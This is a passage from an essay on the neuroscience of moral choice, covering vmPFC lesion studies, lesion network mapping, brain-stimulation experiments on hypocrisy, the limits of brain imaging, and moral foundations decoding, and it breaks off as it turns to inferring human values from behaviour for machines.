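With these models, an experimenter who has watched someone make a series of choices in the shock task can predict most of that person's other choices, and an accumulation model can predict how long those choices will take. The models also give researchers definite quantities to look for in brain scans, such as the net value of an offer or the strength of a conflict. The finding about ill-gotten money would have been hard to obtain without the models.

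But researchers estimate the weight *k* from the choices themselves, by finding the number that best fits a person's behaviour. This describes the behaviour without explaining why *k* is 0.5 in one person and 0.7 in another. Citalopram raises *k*, which shows that brain chemistry affects it, but not what sets it in the first place. Learning is a partial answer, since Qu and colleagues describe how prediction errors could update the values people use in later choices. Some outcomes, however, must already count as good or bad before this learning can start. For example, a child who learns not to hit because it makes others cry must already dislike their crying or the scolding that follows.

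Researchers also don't know how cells might carry out the calculation. For the brain to compute (1 − *k*) × *m* − *k* × *s*, some cells would have to represent the money, others the shocks, and something would have to scale the two signals so they could cancel. The strength of synapses could set the scaling, or a chemical such as serotonin could adjust it from moment to moment. One group of cells might then keep the running total, or one group might gather support for accepting and another for refusing, with each inhibiting the other. With suitable settings, these arrangements would produce nearly the same choices and response times, and fMRI is too coarse to show which one the brain uses.

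## Why can people know what is right and not do it?

The weight *k* in the shock task comes from choices people make with money at stake. If an experimenter first asked them what sum would justify hurting a stranger, many would probably name a higher sum than they later accept. A theory of integration has to explain both the stated sum and the later choice, since they come from the same person. Some of the oldest evidence on gaps between what people say and what they do comes from people whose conduct changed after a brain injury.

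### Injuries to the vmPFC

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, an accountant who had lost much of his vmPFC in his mid-thirties, when surgeons removed a tumour. He remained highly intelligent, but he lost his savings in a business with a disreputable partner, could not keep a job, and divorced twice. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later tested whether he had forgotten how to behave. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, to predict the consequences, and to reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better.

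EVR was more reckless than cruel. The tests also left out much of what makes a decision hard. An examiner presented each problem and waited for an answer, and EVR had nothing to gain by choosing badly.

People injured in infancy do worse than people injured as adults. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable families, with siblings who behaved normally, but they lied, stole and attacked people, and showed no remorse. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning, and mostly justified their answers by whether someone would be punished.

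Two people are limited evidence for a theory, but in 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast between groups of patients. Those whose vmPFC was damaged while they were growing up more often approved of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. Those injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did. Children therefore seem to need the vmPFC to acquire moral understanding, while adults seem able to keep much of that understanding after losing the region. The people injured early are also poor examples of knowing what is right and not doing it, because their judgments are selfish as well as their behaviour.

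Even in patients injured as adults, moral judgment is not entirely normal. In a 2007 study, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain. Like everyone else, the patients condemned plainly selfish cruelty. They gave more utilitarian answers than other people only when a distressing act would save several people. So whether such patients still know right from wrong depends on which questions they are asked.

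Another result from 2007 suggests that these patients have not simply lost their feelings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, whereas someone without feelings should have taken the money. Two years later, Laura Moretti and colleagues found that the difference disappeared when the cash lay in front of the patients. They may have had trouble giving proper weight to a reward they could not see. The same difficulty could make someone less likely to follow a principle when facing an immediate temptation, though none of these experiments tested that.

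### Injuries that preceded crimes

*Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from the medical literature of people who began to commit crimes after a brain injury. The timing was clear in 17 cases, because 15 patients had not offended before the injury and two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve of the 17 had been violent. The damage was most often in the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, but at least seven injuries did not reach this area, and several were in the temporal lobes.

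Darby and colleagues suspected that the injuries disturbed one network at different points. Using a technique called lesion network mapping, they traced each injury onto a standard brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find where activity rose and fell together with activity at the injury's location. All 17 locations were connected in this sense to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 to the vmPFC. They got nearly the same map from 23 further cases in which the timing was less certain.

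The network overlapped with regions that other researchers have linked to valuing options and thinking about other minds, but not with those linked to empathy or self-control. If that is right, the patients may have had less trouble feeling others' pain than using what they knew about other people when making choices. But Darby and colleagues did not scan or test any of the patients, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the patients' moral decision-making was abnormal. The cases therefore can't show that the patients still knew their actions were wrong.

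In January 2026 a team led by Martijn van den Heuvel challenged lesion network mapping. The connections of the healthy brain can be represented as a large table, with one row for each location. Lesion network mapping combines the rows for the injured locations. If the injuries are scattered widely enough, the result will resemble a summary of the whole table, whatever was wrong with the patients. According to VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026), the team got much the same networks even from randomly generated brain changes.

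Defenders of the method reply that researchers can remove the effects common to all injuries by comparing the injuries they are studying with injuries that caused other symptoms. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that van den Heuvel does not think such tests solve the problem, and that other neuroscientists hold views between these two positions. Darby's team made this comparison, using 63 injuries that had caused four other syndromes.

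In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression finds two distinct network injury patterns*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger comparison set of 716 injuries and 22 syndromes. They sorted 61 cases of new aggression by the brain connections of the injured areas, which gave a group of 14 centred on the ACC and a group of 47 centred on the vmPFC. Twenty-five people in the vmPFC group (53 per cent) had reportedly committed crimes, compared with five (36 per cent) in the ACC group. Two more offenders in the ACC group would have nearly closed that gap. The study doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, because 29 patients appear in both. The case descriptions showed no difference between the groups in remorse, empathy or guilt.

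All these collections leave out people who suffered similar injuries and committed no crime. Darby and colleagues cite figures of about 14 per cent for violence or crime after frontal lobe injury, so most such patients would never enter a collection like theirs. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*, the forensic psychiatrist Seena Fazel pointed out that case reports tend to appear only when a doctor suspects a connection. His review of 35 studies, covering 1,288 people, most often found no difference in grey matter between violent people and comparison groups. Graeme Fairchild, another of the experts, added that causation may run the other way, since people who drink and fight are more likely to injure their heads.

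Researchers have also looked at the fibres that carry signals between brain regions. *Forensic neuropathology*, a 2026 review, describes work by Kletenik and colleagues on 17 people whose injuries were associated with crime. They found damage to several tracts, including the right uncinate fasciculus, which joins the orbitofrontal cortex to the front of the temporal lobe. Damage to this tract was especially common among those who had been violent, according to Dolan (2025). This supports the idea that conduct can change when communication between regions fails, but the evidence comes from the same sort of case collection.

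### Honesty against profit

Healthy people also condemn in others what they do themselves. In March 2026, Valley Liu and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China published an experiment on this in *Cell Reports*. *The neuroscience of hypocrisy points to a communication breakdown in the brain* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. Fifty-eight people played a card game in a scanner, in which they had to help a learner identify a hidden number. They could report the number honestly or lie, and lying paid more. They also watched another person play the game and rated that person's decisions on a scale from extremely immoral to extremely moral.

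Liu's team used statistical models to estimate how much weight each participant gave to profit and to honesty. The prospect of profit strongly influenced participants' own choices, but they rated other people on whether those people had been honest.

Dolan and Nautilus differ on what counted as inconsistency. Dolan describes it as the gap between how people played and how they judged others. Nautilus' *Is This Where Morality Lives in the Brain?* (2026) reports that participants also rated the morality of their own play, and that the inconsistent ones judged others more harshly than themselves. A woman who lies for money and admits that it was wrong has failed to act on her principles, but if she rates her lie as acceptable and condemns the same lie in others, she has a double standard. The paper's title refers to the vmPFC's "insufficient representation across tasks", which fits Dolan's description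 better because the tasks were playing and judging.

The pattern of activity in the vmPFC was similar in both tasks for consistent people, but not for inconsistent people. In inconsistent people, the vmPFC was also less active and, while they played, had weaker connections to regions that process rewards and moral rules. Xiaochu Zhang, one of the researchers, concludes that such people know their principles but fail to use them when making the decision.

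That is a reasonable interpretation, but the scans alone do not establish it. Someone who bases her decision on honesty in both tasks is making much the same assessment twice, so her vmPFC activity should be similar even if her consistency originates elsewhere in the brain. An inconsistent person thinks mainly about money in one task and honesty in the other, so her activity should differ. Dolan also mentions that, to protect their reputation, some people may condemn lying while deliberately cheating. These people would not hold the principle at all, so their inconsistency would not be a failure to apply it.

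A person can also be consistent without being honest. Suppose a woman gives honesty a weight of 0.9 when she judges others and 0.3 when she plays for money, so her inconsistency is the difference, 0.6. A man who gives honesty a weight of 0.3 in both tasks may lie as often as she does, but his inconsistency is zero. She could become as consistent as he is either by lying less or by no longer minding when others lie.

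### What happened when researchers stimulated the vmPFC

To find out whether the vmPFC affects consistency or only reflects it, Liu's team recruited 52 more people. Half received transcranial temporal interference stimulation aimed at the vmPFC, and half received a sham version. The method uses two electrical currents that alternate too fast to affect brain cells on their own. Where they overlap, deep in the brain, they produce a slower rhythm that cells can respond to. For example, currents at 2,000 and 2,010 cycles per second would strengthen and weaken each other ten times a second. Afterwards, everyone played the card game and rated another player.

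The people who received real stimulation became more inconsistent than those who received the sham. Nautilus instead reported that stimulation made behaviour "more morally consistent", and attributed the effect to a magnetic field. But laSexta's *El cerebro guarda la clave de por qué algunas personas no aplican*, which draws on an interview with Zhang, reports, as Dolan does, that inconsistency rose, and Zhang explains why.

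Zhang argues that the vmPFC has to coordinate signals about personal gain with signals about social norms, so stimulating it doesn't necessarily make people more consistent, even if inconsistent people have a less active vmPFC. He thinks the stimulation added noise, which weakened the influence of principles and let self-interest take over.

The scans already gave a reason to doubt that more vmPFC activity would mean more morality. Consistent and inconsistent people differed in the pattern of vmPFC activity and in the region's connections, as well as in the amount of activity. Two patterns can have the same total activity and represent quite different things. A rhythm imposed on the whole region doesn't target the specific cells that should fire more or less, so it could raise activity and still disrupt the pattern.

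Still, Zhang offered this explanation already knowing the result. If stimulation had made people more consistent, one could have said that it strengthened the region. Scanning people after stimulation would be a better test, because on Zhang's account their vmPFC patterns in the two tasks should have become less alike. Dolan goes too far in writing that the experiment "proved" that the vmPFC directly controls moral consistency. Because it included a sham group for comparison, the experiment is good evidence that stimulation aimed at this part of the brain can widen the gap between conduct and judgment in one game, played by Chinese adults. It provides little evidence about how the region normally keeps conduct and judgment consistent.

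Other stimulation experiments have had different effects. Yuan, Tabarak and colleagues (2017), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Affects Judgments of Moral Violations*, passed a weak, steady current through the scalp to make the medial prefrontal cortex more excitable. Their 64 participants rated pictures of moral violations before and after, and the current increased their sense of morality and their emotional arousal. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy and Unfairness*, used the same kind of current on the right TPJ and found that it reduced deception in a game about dividing money. The region, type of current and behaviour varied across these experiments and Liu's, so the results don't contradict each other, but it is hard to predict what a person will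 do from knowing only that their brain was stimulated.

### Imaginary and real dilemmas

Moral psychologists mostly study what people say about imaginary situations. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared such answers with what people did when they could keep money or give some up to spare another person painful electric shocks. The real decisions could dramatically contradict the hypothetical ones. In a second study, as the researchers gave people more information about the hypothetical situation, their answers moved step by step towards what people did in reality.

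This helps to explain an apparent conflict with the shock experiments described earlier, in which imaginary and real shocks gave broadly similar results. In those experiments, people knew exactly how much money and how many shocks were on offer. When people are asked only a vague question about hurting someone for profit, they have to imagine the scene, and they may picture their principles more vividly than the money. If so, people say one thing and do another partly because they are answering different questions.

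In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues staged a version of the trolley problem with live mice. Each participant faced two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The five would receive a painful but non-lethal shock unless the participant pressed a button within 20 seconds to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was actually shocked, but the participants did not know this beforehand. Eighty-four per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent who said they would among people who only read about the situation.

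Participants in the real version had first answered a set of ordinary trolley-style dilemmas. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, although they did predict some of what they felt and thought about the decision. This weakens the case for using such answers to predict how people will behave, including in studies of brain activity during imaginary dilemmas.

It is less clear that the result shows people failing to live by their principles. People can disapprove of a man's death to save five others and still give a mouse a brief shock without contradicting themselves. Also, 84 per cent of people made the same choice, which left little variation for their earlier answers to predict, and a single button press is a noisy measure of character. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* objects more generally to calling every decision to act utilitarian and every decision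 not to act deontological. Someone may press the button because five is more than one, or because doing nothing for 20 seconds while a shock approaches is hard to bear.

Making a dilemma real can change people's judgments as well as their actions. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes an experiment in which researchers turned a trolley problem into a small game show and asked whether somebody should press a button that would harm one person to spare others. More people said yes when the person at risk was a player than when it was a member of the audience. When people had only imagined the same kind of game show, this difference was reversed. The researchers suggest that people in a real situation are in an emotional state that they can't fully predict while calmly answering a questionnaire. A person's moral judgment then depends partly on the circumstances in which she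 makes it, so her moral knowledge is not a fixed list that she either follows or ignores.

People's judgments and choices can also differ when nothing real is at stake. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* reports an experiment in which 240 people read 24 dilemmas. Some said whether an act was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. How close the reader was to the potential victim affected what people said they would do more than what they called acceptable. A man may think it right to sacrifice one person for five and still say that he would not sacrifice his brother. He may believe that he owes his brother something that an impartial judge does not, so this need not be hypocrisy.

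### Where a principle can lose its influence

A person might condemn lying and then lie for money for at least three reasons. She may think of the rule but give it too little weight, she may not think of it, or she may never have accepted it and condemn other liars only for show. An experimenter could begin to separate these explanations by changing the conditions. If she gives the rule too little weight, she should lie less as the profit shrinks. If she doesn't think of it, a reminder just before the choice should help even when the profit stays the same. If she is keeping up appearances, she should condemn others less when she rates them anonymously. Liu's experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and the criminal cases include too little information about what the patients believed.

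EVR could give good answers to moral questions in a clinic, but this was not enough to guide his conduct. Acting on a principle must therefore require more than knowing it, and an injury can impair the ability to act on principles while leaving knowledge of them largely intact.

But this does not show that the vmPFC is where the brain combines a principle with the other factors in a decision. The combining might happen elsewhere, with the vmPFC supplying only one input, such as a sense of how guilty a lie would make the person feel. Losing the region would then have much the same effect, because the patient would still know the rule but would no longer expect to feel guilty about breaking it. However, a loss of guilt alone would not explain why these patients also struggle with card games and dinner plans.

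## Why is the integration still unexplained?

Researchers have studied the vmPFC's role in moral conduct for four decades, and they still can't say whether it combines the considerations in a decision or only supplies one of them. One obvious reason is that their instruments are crude. They may also lack a theory of what to look for. The information they need may be spread over much of the brain. And people learn much of what their brains combine, so it varies from person to person and changes with age. All of these explanations could be true, but better scanners would fix only the first problem.

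### What a brain scan averages over

Chen, Santavirta and colleagues (2026), in *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, used fairly typical settings to scan 96 people. Each voxel was a cube 3 millimetres on a side, or 27 cubic millimetres. Human cortex has very roughly 25,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a voxel entirely within the cortex would contain about 675,000. The researchers then smoothed the images to reduce noise, as is usual, by blending each voxel with its neighbours. An adjacent voxel counted half as much as the voxel itself.

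Suppose half the neurons in a voxel fire faster the more an action would hurt someone, and the other half fire faster the more it would pay. An offer with high harm and low profit could then produce the same total activity in the voxel as one with low harm and high profit. The scan would show no difference between the offers, even though the neurons represent the two quantities that a model of the decision needs.

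The signal is also slow. Blood flow peaks about five seconds after a burst of neural activity, and Chen's scanner took 2.6 seconds to record each image. Shenhav and Greene's participants answered questions about moral dilemmas in four or five seconds. By the time the signal peaks, a person may have felt an aversion, counted the lives at stake, weighed one against the other and pressed a button. Researchers can reduce this problem by spacing out the stages of a task, but they can't follow cells that influence each other within milliseconds. EEG is fast enough, but it locates the activity only roughly. Electrodes inside the brain are fast and precise, but surgeons place them where they expect to find seizures.

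The methods that traced the grooming circuit in mice would provide the missing precision, but they permanently alter brain cells, so they can't be used on healthy volunteers. Treating an illness can justify such risks. In 2021, José-Alain Sahel and colleagues reported partly restoring a blind man's sight with a light-sensitive protein, but they put the protein in his eye, which is much easier to reach than the vmPFC.

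So the limits of measurement explain why nobody has a cell-by-cell account of moral choice in people, but perfect measurements might not be enough to produce one. Researchers can use all these tools in mice and still can't calculate how much a mouse will give up to help another, though few have tried.

### Neuroscience applied to a computer chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip, the MOS 6502, to test what perfect measurements would achieve. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to whole instructions. Another team had already photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, which let Jonas and Kording simulate the chip and record every transistor without error. As the chip's behaviours, they used three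 games for the Atari console, which ran on a nearly identical chip. The games were Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

They first removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each game. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this test that one of them was dedicated to Donkey Kong.

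Recording the chip's activity did not help much either:

- Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording display was directly related to that brightness.
- When they averaged activity over whole areas of the chip, as fMRI does with the brain, they saw rhythms much like the brain's. These were by-products of the computation.
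- A statistical method for inferring which areas influence which others found some real connections and missed others.
- A technique that reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

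The parable in the first section, about a neuropsychologist and a hundred damaged computers, made a similar point about lesions. This experiment extends it to recordings, even complete ones. Most findings about the moral brain come from lesions or recordings. For example, people need the vmPFC to make some choices normally, and activity in the ACC tracks another person's pain. Researchers could collect many more such findings, all of them correct, without learning the procedure the brain uses.

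The comparison is unfair to neuroscience in some ways. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, that evolution and engineering produce different designs, and that we should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains. They used long-established methods and simulated only the start of each game. They also suggest that removing transistors would have taught them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Moral psychologists do something like this when they reduce a decision to money and shocks.

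Jonas and Kording add that the right hypothesis about a system's structure would be fairly easy to test. The equation for the shock task is such a hypothesis, but nobody has an equally precise and well-tested hypothesis about how cells carry out the calculation, or how a rule against killing enters into it. This lack of theory is probably a bigger obstacle to explaining the procedure than the lack of data.

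### The worm with a wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* is an example of the same problem. Its usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can fully predict a worm's behaviour from that map. It shows which cells connect, but it doesn't show how strong each connection is or reliably indicate whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Chemicals also carry signals between cells that have no direct connection.

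In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one by one with light and recorded how the others responded. Signals often spread in ways that the wiring did not predict, partly because of these chemicals. So more data did help, by revealing something the map had left out. Wiring has been more informative for some simple behaviours in other animals. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a map of the fruit fly's brain to build a basic model that correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming.

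A complete wiring diagram of a human brain would not by itself explain why a person keeps a promise. The worm's diagram has been available for decades and still does not fully explain its behaviour, which is far simpler. Jonas and Kording do not dismiss wiring diagrams, since their own simulation depended on one.

### Decoding the type of violation

Information about moral concerns may also be spread so widely across the brain that researchers will never find a single place where it is combined. Much of the evidence comes from tests of moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed. According to this theory, people everywhere base moral judgments on the same innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty.

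Frederic Hopp, Sinnott-Armstrong, Weber and colleagues ran the 64-person study described in the first section, published as *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023). All types of moral violation activated shared regions, but each type also produced its own finer pattern across the cortex, and a computer model could identify from the pattern which type a person was judging. In UC Santa Barbara's account, Hopp compares this to a visual region that responds to both houses and faces, but with a different pattern for each.

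If the brain represents each concern across many regions, damage to one region might slightly disturb several concerns without removing any of them. Researchers would then struggle to learn what each region contributes by studying patients with brain damage or by stimulating the brain.

Researchers have not agreed on how many types of moral concern the brain distinguishes. In *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022) scanned 27 people as they judged descriptions of moral violations and breaches of convention. They used an algorithm to find the patterns of brain activity that best separated the types of violation. They would have counted one pattern for each foundation, or type of moral concern, as strong support for the theory, but the algorithm found only two patterns. These separated moral violations from breaches of convention,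 and purity, loyalty, physical harm and fairness from the other foundations. Authority did not group with loyalty and purity, although the theory predicts that it should. Khoudary and colleagues call their results partial evidence that the brain has distinct moral modules.

Chen and colleagues asked 43 people to rate short clips from a film about the Finnish Civil War for 20 qualities, such as care, betrayal and authority. The ratings fell into four types, which the researchers called virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. Another 96 people just watched the film in a scanner. Each type had its own pattern of brain activity, and all four were associated with activity in the TPJ and the inferior parietal lobe next to it.

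The number four comes from ratings of a single film, not from the scans. The virtue group also included pleasure and calmness, and the vice group included displeasure and arousal. The brain patterns for virtue and vice may therefore partly reflect how pleasant or upsetting the scenes were.

### Why decoding a category does not explain it

Suppose one voxel responds to descriptions of bodies and another to descriptions of money. A decoder that subtracts the money voxel's activity from the body voxel's would give most stories about assault a positive score and most stories about fraud a negative one. It would distinguish the two kinds of violation well, even though neither voxel responds to whether an act is wrong.

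In *MoralNet*, Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) report preliminary results that illustrate this problem. They showed 30 people 120 pictures from ten moral categories, such as care, harm and cheating. The researchers could tell any two categories apart better than chance using only activity in the occipital lobe, which processes vision. They also trained an artificial neural network on the pictures, without any brain data. It chose the right category for 27 per cent of new pictures, compared with 24 per cent for a simpler model that used only the objects in each picture.

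Lauer and colleagues conclude that the visual system represents features relevant to moral intuitions. But if pictures of harm often contain weapons and pictures of care often contain children, a decoder could tell them apart without detecting any moral evaluation. The violations in Hopp's study were described in words, so this visual explanation does not apply in the same way. But the stories differed in subject matter as well as in the kind of wrong, which could contribute to the patterns.

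Even a decoder that did detect a moral category would reveal little about integration, because knowing that someone is thinking about loyalty doesn't tell us how much weight she gives it against fairness. *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations* comes closer, because it concerns how wrong people find an act. It reports a widespread pattern of brain activity that predicted the severity of people's judgments, using data from 151 people across several studies and cultures. The pattern overlapped only partly with those for disgust and unpleasant feelings in general.

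However, activity that accompanies a judgment may only reflect the conclusion a person has reached. An election-night graphic can accurately show who is winning without showing why people voted as they did. To explain the judgment, researchers would have to show how feelings, rules and beliefs about intention produce the pattern of activity, and that changing the pattern changes the judgment. According to the preprint itself, nobody yet knows how the brain computes wrongness and turns it into a graded judgment.

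Distributed coding makes integration harder to study, but not impossible to explain. A computer chip also spreads its operations over many transistors, and engineers can explain those operations because they know what each group computes.

### Moral judgment from childhood to old age

A theory of how people make moral decisions at thirty may not describe how they make them at six or eighty. *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan* (Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher, 2025) reviews evidence that young children and older adults tend to focus more on outcomes, while people in between focus more on intentions.

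Some of this evidence comes from a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer chooses between two fixed offers. Players of all ages rejected an offer that gave the proposer 8 units and them 2 when he could have split the money equally. In other rounds, his only alternative was another 8–2 split, so he could not be fair. Older children and adolescents accepted the 8–2 offer in these rounds more often than younger children did. Activity in the TPJ and DLPFC also increased with age, and was greater in players who were more sensitive to intentions.

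Children's sense of fairness also changes with age. Three- to five-year-olds look unhappy when they receive less than another child, but neutral or pleased when they receive more. Adults tend to dislike receiving either less or more than others. The evidence on guilt is mixed. In one influential study, 8-year-olds were more likely to feel guilty than 4-year-olds, and researchers around the world have replicated that result. But in another experiment, toddlers who thought they had broken an adult's favourite toy already looked guilty or ashamed to observers.

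Lockwood and colleagues link these changes to greater use of model-based learning and reasoning about other minds in adulthood, both of which decline in old age. In the models described earlier, both the considerations a person takes into account and the weights she gives them can therefore change. But many such studies compare people of different ages at one time, so some apparent effects of age may be differences between generations.

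### Do infants prefer helpers?

Researchers could more easily explain how the brain integrates moral considerations if they knew what children start with. Lockwood and colleagues describe a dispute between those who think infants have an innate moral sense and those who put more emphasis on the social environment. The most famous evidence for an innate sense is a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched a wooden character with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Of the 28 infants, aged 6 or 10 months, 26 then reached for the helper.

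In 2024, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published a replication carried out in 37 laboratories. They analysed data from 567 infants between about five and ten months old, some of whom saw a control version in which the characters pushed a lifeless object. Among those who saw the climber, 49 per cent chose the helper, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

The replication used videos instead of live puppets, which may have mattered to infants, so it does not prove that they have no preference for helpers. But it is hard to reconcile with the almost unanimous choice in the original experiment, and it makes the case for an innate moral sense much weaker. If infants did reliably favour helpers, researchers developing a theory of integration could take that preference as given and study what learning adds to it. Without that starting point, they will find it harder to know which evaluations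 they need to explain by learning.

### One procedure, opposed moral codes

Moral foundations theory holds that the foundations are shared across cultures but people endorse them to different degrees. According to *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, liberals more strongly endorse care and fairness, while conservatives more strongly endorse loyalty, authority and sanctity. Hopp's team found that political orientation also affected how people's brains responded to moral violations.

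Under the weighted-sum model, two people could use the same procedure and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a nurse reports a colleague for stealing from patients, and two people both rate the decision to report +6 for fairness and −5 for loyalty. One gives fairness a weight of 0.7 and loyalty 0.3, so her total is 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 5 = +2.7, and she approves. The other reverses the weights, gets 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 5 = −1.7, and condemns the nurse.

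The two people could use the same brain regions, and even the same kinds of circuit, to reach these verdicts. The weights could come from learning. Under the learning rule that Cushman borrows, a child could come to dislike or admire informers depending on whether his parents scold or praise him for telling on his brother.

Even someone who fully understood the procedure would need to know each person's weights to say what that person thinks of the nurse. Neuroscience might explain how experience changes those weights, but researchers would also need to know what experiences each person has had. Part of the gap therefore concerns upbringing and culture, which are often easier to study by observing and questioning people than by scanning their brains.

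### Perhaps there is no moral integrator

Some researchers would say that the search for a mechanism of moral integration rests on a mistake. *How does morality work in the brain?* found no brain region unique to morality, and suggests that a thought may be moral because of its content rather than the circuit that produces it. If so, searching for a moral integrator could be like searching a microprocessor for a transistor specific to the game Donkey Kong.

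Some evidence supports this view. In Chen and colleagues' film study, brain regions that responded to more social features also responded to more moral dimensions. The view also fits the trouble that patients with vmPFC damage have with everyday choices. The difference that Zhu and colleagues found between moral and perceptual choices is only weak evidence against it, because perceptual choices need not involve values.

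The deflationary view is probably right that the brain has no separate moral mechanism. But that view does not explain how the brain combines concern for a friend's feelings with a rule against lying. The brain probably does this with the same general processes it uses to choose between dinner and a film, which scientists do not fully understand. If so, research on ordinary choices could help to explain moral ones.

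### Obligation as a way to stay predictable

General accounts of decision-making do not easily explain why some actions feel obligatory. The psychologist Jordan Theriault-Brown proposes an explanation in *Morality is a trick our brains use to save energy*. He starts with ordinary social norms and asks readers to imagine jumping onto a table in a crowded café and screaming. Most people feel anxious at the thought, which he calls a "sense of should".

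His explanation depends on how much energy the brain uses to process surprises. Signalling between neurons uses a lot of energy, and a brain can save some of it by filtering out what it already expects and encoding only the difference, much as a compressed image file leaves out predictable detail. Unexpected events therefore probably take more energy to process than expected ones. Breaking a norm provokes reactions that are hard to predict, so the brain learns to anticipate discomfort from it. On this account, people follow norms to avoid that discomfort, even when nobody threatens to punish them.

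Theriault-Brown extends the idea to people who die for a cause. He suggests that abandoning their deepest principles would force their brains to rebuild their entire model of who they are. This might help explain why some rules feel absolute rather than very important, which the weighted-sum models struggled to explain. It also explains why people can feel obliged to do terrible things, since a cruel rule can make life as predictable as a kind one.

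But the theory is difficult to test. An employee who reports fraud at his company may feel a strong duty to do so, although his colleagues' reactions will be far less predictable than if he had kept quiet. Theriault-Brown could reply that silence would have made the employee unpredictable to himself. Unless someone can measure both kinds of unpredictability in advance, the theory is compatible with whatever the employee does. The extra energy use is also an assumption, which Theriault-Brown describes as likely.

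An experimenter could start by telling participants exactly how onlookers will react if they break a rule. If the feeling of obligation comes from uncertainty about other people's reactions, it should weaken when participants know what to expect, even if they expect disapproval. If it is simply fear of disapproval, it should grow stronger when disapproval is certain. Neither result would explain how the brain weighs a felt obligation against money, sympathy and everything else.

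### What more data could settle

Larger studies would make many of the existing findings more reliable. *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues) combines four fMRI studies of moral judgment, with 152 adults from several countries. A correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.5 in a sample of 16, the size of Wiech and colleagues' study, and about ±0.16 in a sample of 152. Samples of this size could show which links between brain activity and judgment are real, and which of those hold across cultures. But each voxel would still pool hundreds of thousands of cells, however many people took part.

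Other kinds of data could also help. More single-cell recordings in patients could show whether the cells that respond to another person's pain also respond to the patient's own. By following the same children for many years, researchers could measure how much weight the children give to intentions and outcomes as they grow up, and separate the effects of age from those of generation.

Data alone are less likely to reveal the procedure. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) predicted that new techniques might eventually make brain data harder to interpret than to obtain. Simple decisions in animals may be the most promising place to work on both obtaining and interpreting data. Rats already choose between extra food and sparing a neighbour a shock. Researchers could record the cells that respond to each, vary the amounts, and look for where the two signals combine. A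 good theory should then predict how much silencing one set of cells changes the rat's choices. This would explain integration at the level of cells, which nobody has yet done for any choice of this kind, though it would not explain how people apply a principle.

Researchers could also follow Jonas and Kording's advice to test their methods on systems they already understand. They could write one program that adds up moral considerations and another that applies a rule unless a strong emotional signal overrides it. They could then simulate brain scans from both, with realistic blurring and noise, and check whether the usual analyses can tell the programs apart. If the analyses fail, running them on more scans of people will not reveal which procedure the brain uses.

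## Can a person's values be inferred from their choices?

Someone who wants a machine to act on human values could try to infer those values from behaviour, without modelling the brain. This means observing what a person does, working out what they must want for that behaviour to make sense, and giving the machine the result as its goal. The method requires no theory of how the brain combines a feeling, a rule and a sum of money, but it does require an assumption about how wants lead to actions. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred values can be wrong too.

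### Inverse reinforcement learning

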